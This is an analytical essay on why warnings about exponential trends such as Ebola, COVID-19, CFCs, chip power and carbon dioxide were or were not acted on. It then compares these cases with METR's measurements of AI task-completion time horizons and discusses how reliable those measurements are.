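By 31 August 2014, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola. Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. In September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, which projected 550,000 cases in these two countries by 20 January 2015 if there were no further action or changes in behaviour. They estimated that the true number was 2.5 times the reported one, which gave the widely quoted figure of 1.4 million.

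A rough check gives a similar answer. The two countries had reported 2,914 cases by the end of August, and their combined total was doubling about every 20 days. Over the 142 days to 20 January, that gives

2,914 · 2^(142/20) ≈ 400,000

The model's figure is higher, probably because Liberia's faster growth comes to dominate the total.

The final count was about 28,600 cases, including those in Guinea, and more than 11,000 deaths. This count leaves out unreported cases, so the fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000, which was still about 19 times too high.

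The model did well over a week or two, with estimates for mid-September within 9% of the reported figures. Meltzer and colleagues cautioned that it might be wiser to project only three months ahead, and that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" once the promised aid arrived. In another of their scenarios, health workers and communities safely isolated 70% of patients by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. The 550,000 figure was a projection of what would happen without further intervention, which nobody can test directly because people did intervene.

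CDC staff attribute much of the gap to the response. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the agency's role, calls the projection "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the global response. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, report that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015. On this view, the projection did not come true partly because it helped prompt the response.

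Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October, when the country's total was about 6,200. They calculated this by rerunning the CDC's own model as if isolated patients had stayed at home. If that model overestimated the spread, their estimate of prevented cases is also too high.

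The timing is also a reason not to give the projection much credit in Liberia. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity to the cessation of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* (Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen, 2019) estimates that by about the third week of September each Liberian case was infecting fewer than one other person on average. The CDC published its paper on 26 September, when foreign governments had only recently promised help. Sierra Leone's epidemic kept growing for longer, so aid had more time to affect it. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine concluded that the local and international response, which included more than 1,500 new treatment beds in Sierra Leone, substantially reduced transmission.

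In Lofa County, in northern Liberia, changes in people's behaviour seem to have mattered more than treatment beds. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* (Fast, Mekaru and colleagues, 2015) simulated the outbreak with the county's actual treatment capacity. When the model was fitted to data from June and July and assumed that nobody changed their behaviour, half of its runs produced at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November. The county reported 623. The model fitted the data well only when it assumed that people gradually became more willing to seek treatment, avoid contact and bury the dead safely. The 13,411 figure is very uncertain because it was extrapolated from only seven weeks of early data. Weekly cases in Lofa began to fall in mid-August, more than a month before the CDC published its projection.

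Uekermann and colleagues asked whether the epidemic could have slowed without any of these changes. In their best fit for Liberia, about 2,500 people at very high risk cause most of the early growth, and once most of them have been infected, the epidemic can no longer sustain itself. Growth would then be roughly logistic, with a ceiling set by the size of this group rather than by Liberia's population of 4.3 million. The model matches the national totals quite well, but only if the high-risk group faces more than 1,000 times the ordinary risk and accounts for nearly half of all cases. By comparison, health workers faced about 100 times the ordinary risk and accounted for less than a tenth of cases. Uekermann and colleagues therefore thought uneven risk was unlikely to fully explain the slowdown.

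Other forecasts made the same kind of error. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, by Chretien and colleagues, reviewed 66 studies. Of the 22 models that forecast case numbers assuming no further measures, 18 predicted too many cases. The error grew with each week forecast ahead, and it was about 90% lower in models that included some slowing of growth. This is a strong argument for assuming some slowing in any long forecast, but it doesn't show what caused the slowing, because the same adjustment can represent cautious behaviour, foreign aid or uneven risk.

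Nobody has divided the gap into exact shares, and it may be impossible because the causes interact. The early decline in Liberia makes it likely that the total would have stayed well below 550,000 even with much less foreign help. Acting was still sensible, because in the CDC's model every 30 days of delay roughly tripled the number of daily cases at the peak, about what a 20-day doubling time implies (2^(30/20) ≈ 2.8). The epidemic also killed more than 11,000 people, even though it was only a twentieth as large as projected.

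### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. Critics of environmental and health regulation have published long lists of supposed examples. For a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 of them and checked each against later scientific reviews. To count as a regulatory false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions:

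- Regulators suspected a risk and took measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label.
- Later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

Only four of the 88 cases passed. About a third were real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the precaution had created a new risk.

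In the best documented of the four, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in January 1976 and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and every new flu strain scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

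The other three cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of irradiated food, and the US government's 1971 decision to have farmers plant extra corn because it feared a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced.

Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The 88 cases were all disputed and came mostly from a handful of critical books, so four out of 88 doesn't measure how often warnings prove false. The criteria also make it hard for a case to count as a false alarm, because scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. Setting aside the unsettled cases leaves four false alarms and roughly 30 real risks, so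 about one in eight of the settled warnings was false.

Counting only cases where a government acted leaves out some harmful mistakes. When a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, regulators kept recommending the vaccine, so the case doesn't count, even though many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. A response can also be out of proportion to a real risk. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but that doesn't settle whether earlier warnings about forests in general were exaggerated.

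The review has a more basic limitation as evidence about exponential trends. Neither saccharin nor food irradiation involved a doubling quantity, and the swine flu decision relied on the history of earlier pandemics, not on a growing number of cases.

### Which warnings people remember

COVID-19, the ozone hole and global warming are famous because of how they turned out. Few people write about an outbreak that doubled five times and died out, or a pollutant whose use levelled off before it did any harm. Suppose 100 exponential trends cause alarm and 10 go on to do serious damage. If people remember all 10 but only 5 of the other 90, two thirds of the warnings they remember were right, although the true rate was one in ten. Studying the famous cases more closely cannot correct this, because it still leaves out the forgotten false alarms.

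People who collect cases for a purpose add their own bias. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings contained only cases where governments had failed to act. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Only 5 of the 34 case studies in the second volume describe precautionary action. The critics' books lean towards scares that came to nothing. Successful prevention is also easy to misclassify, because a danger that people averted can later look like one that never existed.

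The Ebola review and the yearly electricity forecasts are better evidence, because they include forecasts that nobody would remember individually. Most of them were too high. But the 22 Ebola models all described one epidemic, and the utilities all faced the same oil shock and slow economy, so each set is closer to a single observation than to a large sample. To estimate a general rate, someone would have to record warnings as people make them, including the expected date and level of harm, and then note who acted and what happened.

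A planner who doesn't know the rate can still work out how high it would need to be. If a precaution costs C and would prevent harm worth H, it pays on average when the probability of the harm is greater than C/H. The swine flu programme cost $135 million, and the relatively mild pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of that, the programme was worth its price at any probability above

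135/3,900 ≈ 3.5%

or about 7% if it could have prevented half. This leaves out the vaccine's side effects, and storing the doses might have been better still. But even if nine such alarms in ten were false, paying for the vaccine each time would have been reasonable. The Supply System's utilities needed to be much surer of their forecast, because they were committing billions of dollars to plants that would be worth almost nothing if demand slowed before anyone had finished them.

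## What separates warnings that were acted on from those that were not?

In the historical cases, decision-makers tended to act early when they had an inexpensive or profitable response ready. Understanding the exponential trend affected when they acted more than whether they acted. Most general accounts of ignored warnings instead blame biased leaders, unpersuasive experts, obstructive companies or unclear responsibilities. Each explanation fits some of the cases, but none distinguishes the successes from the failures well.

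### From noticing a danger to acting on it

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins examined disasters that caught organisations off guard even though their leaders had the information to see them coming. To prevent such a disaster, leaders have to recognise the threat, give it priority, and mobilise people and money. They can fail at any of these steps because of their own biases, the way their organisation works or political pressure.

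Bazerman later applied the scheme to global warming in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*. He thought American leaders had recognised the problem but had not made it a priority, partly because oil, coal and car companies lobbied against action. No single agency was responsible for preventing the harm, and leaders get little credit for averting a disaster that voters never knew was coming.

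Much of his evidence comes from psychology experiments. In one, participants considered vaccinating children against a disease that would kill 10 out of every 10,000. The vaccine's side effects would kill fewer, but many participants would not accept even one such death to save several other children. A government considering a lockdown faces a similar choice, because a lockdown does visible harm to save people nobody can identify.

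The scheme is useful for identifying the step at which a response failed. In February 2020, Britain had recognised the danger of COVID-19 but had not mobilised against it, and Intel recognised its heat problem about five years before it changed course. But any failure to prevent a disaster must occur at one of the three steps, so the scheme does not predict which warnings leaders will heed.

Hindsight is also a problem. Bazerman considers the attacks of 11 September 2001 predictable because airline security had known weaknesses, though he accepts that nobody could have known the exact plan. Sealing every cockpit door would have cost about $1 billion and, he argues, would have prevented them. He may well be right about the doors, but governments know of many weaknesses at any time, and it is much easier to tell afterwards which one they should have paid to fix.

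One of his own examples of bias also looks less convincing now. He described the hope that new technology would solve climate change as probably an illusion and an excuse for inaction. It was certainly an excuse for some people, but solar panels, wind turbines and electric vehicles have since become so cheap that the hope looks much more reasonable than it did in 2006.

### Can anyone pick out the right warning in advance?

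Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R.P. Eddy tried to answer this question in *Warnings* (2017). They call an expert whose correct warning is ignored a Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their "Cassandra coefficient" is a list of 24 factors that describe the person giving the warning, the decision-makers, the issue and the critics.

Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning matters most. A typical Cassandra is a recognised expert who works from data and has never predicted a disaster before. Decision-makers often ignore such people because they have plans of their own or can't follow the mathematics. The mathematics was an obstacle for Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times and presented lawyers with calculations showing that Bernie Madoff was running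 a fraud.

The book's evidence is mostly stories about people who turned out to be right. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who invests for a living, applied the 24 factors to the Madoff case and found they would have given the warnings fairly low priority. The reviewer also ignores most warnings about individual companies, because thousands of competent people issue them and the correct ones look too much like the mistaken ones.

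The book has one useful comparison. Many people warned that Japan's tsunami defences did not account for a huge wave in 869. Officials believed at least one of them, so one nuclear site had adequate protection. The only difference Bayesian Investor could find was that the successful warner seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, objects that the method depends on an analyst's subjective judgement and offers no way to rank new dangers against familiar ones such as hostile states. He thinks that in practice governments decide according to who has power and what their incentives are.

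The historical cases support Garber more than Clarke. According to MIT News, Clarke says that people dismiss problems that have never happened before, which he calls "first occurrence syndrome". But governments restricted industrial gases even though such gases had never destroyed the ozone layer before, and Britain waited even though pandemics had happened many times. The quality of the experts doesn't explain which warnings were acted on either. Leading scientists warned about carbon dioxide, and the people who warned Intel ran its circuit research and its chip architecture.

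Some political scientists doubt that ignored warnings were usually as good as people later remember. Christoph Meyer raises this possibility in *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019) and disputes the common view that leaders simply lack the will to act. He and two colleagues studied attempts to warn three governments and three international organisations about conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. In *Warning about War*, they attribute how these attempts turned out to the type of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the person warning and the person listening.

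*How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) also distinguishes signs of danger from warnings. The low ozone readings that Antarctic stations recorded in 1981 were a sign, but they could not have persuaded any government because the scientists did not publish them.

Even a real warning may be too general to use. In Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19*, the intelligence scholar Dahl describes how the US director of national intelligence warned about pandemics in a January 2019 report. The report also covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, environmental change and much else, so it did not make clear what officials should act on first. Specific intelligence about the new virus came late, and many leaders were unwilling to listen to it.

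An exponential trend can make a general warning more specific by supplying an approximate date. But The Cipher Brief gives an example where a specific warning was not enough. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies predicted the invasion and its likely timing, and the government made much of this public. The policy response still fell short of the warning, though a stronger response might not have prevented the invasion.

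### Companies, voters and institutions

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) continues a 2001 study of 14 hazards. Across the two volumes, the agency attributes delay to the novelty of the problems, inconsistent evaluation of the evidence, opposition from companies and leading scientists, and institutions that favour the status quo and the short term.

Two of the agency's cases show that neither visible harm nor a good substitute guarantees action. In 1956 Japanese officials identified a severe disease of the nervous system among people who had eaten fish from Minamata Bay, and attributed it to waste from a chemical factory. The factory continued its mercury-releasing process until 1968. In 1925 American experts warned about the health effects of adding lead to petrol. An alcohol additive worked equally well and experts judged it cleaner, but companies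 chose lead and later sold leaded petrol around the world.

These volumes are stronger on individual histories than on general causes, because most of the cases are failures and the agency deliberately invited authors who were already heavily involved in their subjects. What counts as a failure also matters. Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists CFCs and the ozone hole among the 2001 cases, though many people consider this the great success of environmental policy. Governments took 13 years after the first warning to agree on limits, but they did so before anyone had proved the harm.

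Elected governments may also have weak incentives to prepare. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that voters want more money for both, but that legislators are more willing to spend on relief. The two findings may be compatible, since people can favour preparation without changing their vote over it.

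Monnier, Benett and colleagues argue in *Warning Without Response* that the obstacles are more practical: organisations that try to prevent wars often have unclear mandates and no agreed trigger for responding, and in some places they lack the staff and resources to act quickly. They recommend setting thresholds and procedures in advance. They are arguing for more spending on prevention and do not test this advice against cases, but such preparation was an important difference between Taiwan and Britain in early 2020.

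### Comparing the six cases

Taiwan acted early against COVID-19, chipmakers planned around growing transistor counts, and governments restricted CFCs before the harm was proved. Britain acted late against COVID-19, Intel acted late on chip heat, and governments did little about carbon dioxide for decades.

| Case | Was the measured quantity the harm? | Danger level known? | Doubling time against response lag | Cost of acting and who bore it | Substitute or plan ready? | Who had to agree? | Visible harm first? |
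|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Nearly (infections) | Roughly (intensive care beds) | 3 days against at least 9 | Very high; everyone | No lockdown plan | Four governments | Yes, in China and Italy |
| COVID-19 in Taiwan | Nearly (infections) | No | No local growth yet | Low at first; travellers, patients, mask exporters | Yes, since SARS | One government | Yes, in Wuhan, and from SARS |
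| Transistor counts | No harm | None | About 2 years against several | High but profitable; chipmakers and suppliers | Yes, industry plans from 1992 | No binding agreement needed | No harm |
| Chip power density | Yes (heat) | Roughly (200 watts per chip) | 2.5 years against about 4 | Lost clock speed; Intel, then programmers | Yes, several cores per chip | One company | Partly; chips already ran hot |
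| CFCs | No | No | 29 years against at least 7 | Modest; chemical companies and their customers | For sprays; not yet for most other uses | One country for a spray ban; 24 and the European Commission signed the treaty | Ozone hole, cause unproved |
| Carbon dioxide | No | No | 17.5 years before 1973, about 47 since 1979, against about 50 | Very high; almost everyone | No cheap one | Most large economies | No |

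The lags are rough estimates. For chips, the doubling time comes from Borkar's projection of a whole processor's power use, and the lag is an assumed design time. For CFCs, the doubling time is for CFC-11 emissions in the early 1980s, and the lag runs from the signing of the treaty to the peak of ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere.

Having a direct measure of the harm and a known danger level doesn't explain much about which warnings were acted on, though both should help. Britain and Intel had something close to both and acted late, while the negotiators who restricted CFCs had neither. The number of parties that had to agree doesn't explain much either. Dozens of governments agreed on a treaty to restrict CFCs, but Intel was late even though it could have changed course without anyone else's consent.

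The lag looks more promising. It spanned at least three doublings in Britain, nearly three for carbon dioxide before 1973, 1.6 for chip power and about a quarter of one for CFCs. But CFC emissions were growing slowly by the 1980s, partly because American consumers had already given up spray cans. At the growth rate of the 1960s, the seven-year lag would have spanned 1.6 doublings, the same as for chip power. The number of doublings also measures how early people need to act rather than their willingness to do so.

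Whether a warning was acted on best matches how much acting cost and whether a substitute or plan was ready. Taiwan could start with cheap measures it had already prepared, and chipmakers expected to profit from acting. Britain had an expensive option and no plan for it, and for carbon dioxide almost every option looked expensive. Intel fits this pattern less well, because it knew of an alternative by 2001 but waited until 2004 to act.

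### Was it ever enough to understand the curve?

Understanding the curve was not enough by itself to produce timely action in any of the six cases. Intel's engineers had calculated where its power trend was heading. American officials had a good estimate of future warming in 1979. The British government had already been through one wave of COVID-19 when it responded late to the second.

A correct understanding was not always necessary either. Taiwan acted before it had any growth of its own to measure. Negotiators relied on models that had failed to predict the Antarctic ozone hole when they agreed to cut CFCs. The chipmakers understood their trend and acted on it consistently for decades, but they had a strong financial reason to do so.

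The growth estimate mattered most when officials were already close to acting, as in Britain in March 2020. Teaching leaders about exponential growth is therefore most useful if they also have a response they are prepared to use.

### Cheap action, prepared plans and profit

Comparing decisions within one case is more informative than comparing cases as different as a virus and a computer chip, because more of the circumstances stay the same. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most sprays, which had cheap alternatives, but not in refrigerators, which had none, although the evidence against the gases was the same for both. This is probably the best evidence that low cost makes early action more likely. Low cost was not sufficient, however, since most of Europe could have used the same alternatives and did not ban the sprays.

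Prepared plans also help, especially if the first steps cause little disruption, as in Taiwan and South Korea. But they aren't always enough. By Britain's second wave, the government knew how to run a lockdown, but it still put off the decision because another one would be so disruptive.

Private profit was the strongest motive in some cases, but it kept lead in petrol as well as keeping transistor counts growing. Companies have a commercial reason to prevent harm when the harm reduces their own sales, as overheating chips eventually did for Intel, or when they expect a law against it, as American CFC makers did. Oil companies had neither reason in the 1980s, because most of the damage from their products would fall on other people decades later.

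Whether a warning was acted on therefore seems to depend more on how much acting would burden the decision-makers than on any other single factor. A prepared plan matters partly because it lets them start while that burden is still small.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

With so few cases, some factor would often seem to fit by chance. Suppose that none of the seven factors mattered and that a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case. The chance that at least one would line up perfectly with the six outcomes, in either direction, is

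1 − (1 − 2/2^6)^7 ≈ 20%

If one exception is allowed, the chance rises to about 82%. The table contains an obvious example of such a coincidence. Decision-makers acted late where they roughly knew the danger level and early where they did not, except in the case of carbon dioxide. This pattern is not a good reason to think that not knowing the danger level helps.

The result also depends on how the cases are classified. Transistor counts were never a danger, and leaving them out reduces the comparison to five cases. CFCs count as a success here, but someone judging by the Antarctic ozone hole could reasonably call the treaty late, which would weaken the link between modest cost and early action. All six cases are also famous, and anyone who judges today whether an option was cheap already knows the outcome.

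A harder problem is that low costs encourage early action, and acting early also lowers costs. Taiwan's first measures were cheap partly because it took them in January, and the Montreal Protocol itself created much of the market for CFC substitutes. Six cases are too few to separate the two effects.

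## How closely do AI task-horizon trends resemble these precedents?

The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to under four. The trend resembles early COVID-19 case counts because it doubles steadily, and Moore's law because the companies behind it profit from continuing it. But it measures what AI models can do, not the harm they cause, and there is no agreed level at which it signals danger. AI also seems to be speeding up its own development at one leading company, so the doubling time could fall further.

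### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

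1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays experienced professionals to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length.
3. A model attempts every task several times.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

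On this curve, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The same curve gives the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which can be far shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

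The 50% figure is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon describes how difficult a task a model can do, measured by how long the task takes people, though it is often taken to mean how long the model can work without help. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour tasks done in a row don't count as one long task. METR compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

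### From seven months to under four

In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour for the best models. Most of the tasks behind that estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), so it added longer ones to keep up in a January 2026 revision, which also dropped flawed tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added harder tasks again on 20 November and found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers.

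| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 revision, recent models | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Extending the seven-month doubling trend from one hour in March 2025 would have given a forecast of about seven hours by November 2026 (2^(20/7) ≈ 7), which would have been too low by a factor of nearly four. The forecasts of electricity demand and Ebola cases were instead too high, because growth slowed.

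Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, allowed for some acceleration in her January 2026 forecast. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than roughly 40. After the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came out in February, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. Her correction may have been premature, although METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

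### How firm is the curve?

METR's time-horizon estimates are least reliable for the best models, because METR has few very long tasks and often lacks good measurements of how long those tasks take people. The January 2026 version of its task suite had 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For 29% of them, METR could not obtain valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

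In March, a METR researcher estimated that four fifths of the experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length (METR, 2026). Many tasks that appear very long are probably shorter ones that the experts overestimated, which would make the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower those models' horizons by around 30%, though the researcher could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

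METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on a few tasks. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, which is partly why it needed the harder ones it introduced in November.

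The doubling time is much less uncertain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals.

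As with an epidemic whose testing misses a constant share of cases, such an error would leave the slope unchanged. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of 2.3-fold moves any forecast date by

3.6 · log2(2.3) ≈ 4.3 months

Somebody planning years ahead can tolerate that error more easily than somebody with a year to prepare. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would be even faster than measured.

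Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found a different flaw. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the models of early 2025, which had horizons of an hour. Some of the growth in those years was therefore less impressive than it looked, but this can't explain the fast growth since, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the overall trend has been exponential.

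### The argument for an S-curve

Early in 2026 the preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued that METR's data fitted an S-curve whose steepest point had already passed. A simple logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so if the horizon itself follows one and has passed that point, its ceiling is less than twice its current level. The best published horizon at the start of the year was about five hours, which would have put the ceiling below ten hours.

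METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6 was already above the ten-hour ceiling, although its confidence interval reached down to 5.3 hours. The November figure of 27 hours makes that ceiling unlikely. METR had responded to curve fits that predict a ceiling by saying that it had seen no slowing, and that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The second point applies to METR as well, because early data can't rule out a ceiling at 100 or 1,000 hours any better than they could establish one at ten.

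One estimate of when growth would slow has therefore failed, but the idea that it will slow has not been refuted. In METR's tests, an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that accelerates until it becomes vertical), but a good fit to past data doesn't show how long the growth will last either.

### Weaker results where judgment matters

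Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes a conclusion many people draw from the chart, that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR doesn't draw that conclusion. In explaining the measure, it notes that most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and that models do worse on messier tasks.

The November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these weak results are not evidence that progress has stopped.

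A likely cause is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. It works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have deliberately aimed for improvement. Epoch also gave six models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though two of them ranked highest on its index of AI capability.

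The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared an extrapolation of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

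Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, which relied on a different index of AI capability and gave a figure well above anything METR measured. METR's best result for public models in November was about 27 hours at 50% success. If that was about ten times the 80% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be under three hours, which is still more than ten times what Naam found inside the two companies.

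Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that finding holds up, it would matter more than the gap itself, because a constant tenfold gap would only delay progress by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the current pace. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, and the mix of work that staff hand to AI may change as the models improve.

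### Who has compared AI with the earlier cases?

The most pointed comparison is with COVID-19. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025) that commentators were dismissing AI as they had dismissed the virus in early 2020, by looking at its present shortcomings and ignoring the trend. He extended METR's chart and predicted that models could work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. They reached that level in February on METR's measure. Marc Warner, who co-founded the British AI company Faculty and saw the pandemic response from inside government, has also compared AI to COVID-19.

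Both men have worked for companies that sell AI, which is a reason to check their arguments, though Schrittwieser's prediction has held up. The comparison helps explain why people can overlook a steady trend. It is less useful for deciding what to do, since in March 2020 anyone could see from Wuhan and Lombardy what would happen if the growth continued.

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a different lesson in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), years before METR's chart. Some people had hoped that gradual AI progress would be safer than a sudden leap because institutions could learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of those chances and most institutions had wasted them. Her argument doesn't depend on any growth rate, so doubts about time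 horizons don't weaken it. The performance of Taiwan and South Korea suggests that institutions don't always fail in this way.

Others have compared the task-horizon chart to longer-running trends. Nguyen and Fithian cite a New York Times article that compared it to Moore's law, and an essay by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide measured at Mauna Loa. Steinhardt hoped the chart could orient strategy on AI risk as the Keeling Curve did for the climate. But governments did little about carbon dioxide for decades after the curve became famous, so the chart would have to prompt action sooner.

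### Infections, tonnes and hours

Each infection is a small harm, and twice as many infections do roughly twice as much damage until hospitals fill up. A longer time horizon does no harm in itself. It is a proxy for ability, which people may use for good or ill, so it is more like CFC emissions or carbon dioxide than a case count. But those are amounts of a physical substance, whereas Nguyen and Fithian point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the tasks METR chose and the model it fitted.

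Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that AI ability has no natural scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but no measure of AI has this property. Lewis therefore thinks nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially, stalling or jumping, because any of these patterns could be an artefact of the measure. For example, in the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, equal multiples of human time did not mean equal steps in difficulty.

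The objection is valid for claims about how fast AI is "really" improving, but it matters less for forecasts of when models will be able to do a particular thing. If a dangerous project would take a skilled person 500 hours, the date on which models can do 500-hour tasks is the same whether the chart shows hours, their logarithm or any other scale that preserves their order. A planner only needs to know which task length corresponds to the danger, but nobody knows that length.

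### A trend without a danger level

Britain could count its intensive care beds, and Intel knew roughly how many watts a chip could take, but AI has no agreed threshold of this kind. One often discussed candidate is a model that can do all the work of AI researchers. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest model it examined that autumn, could fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment on several kinds of evidence rather than a number of hours. Other dangers, such as cyberattacks, might arrive at much lower levels of capability.

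Two arbitrary levels show how much the answer varies. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the formula d · log2(X/x0) gives:

| Task length | Time left if horizons double every 3.6 months | Time left if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, about a working month | 9 months | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours, about a working year | 22 months | 43 months |

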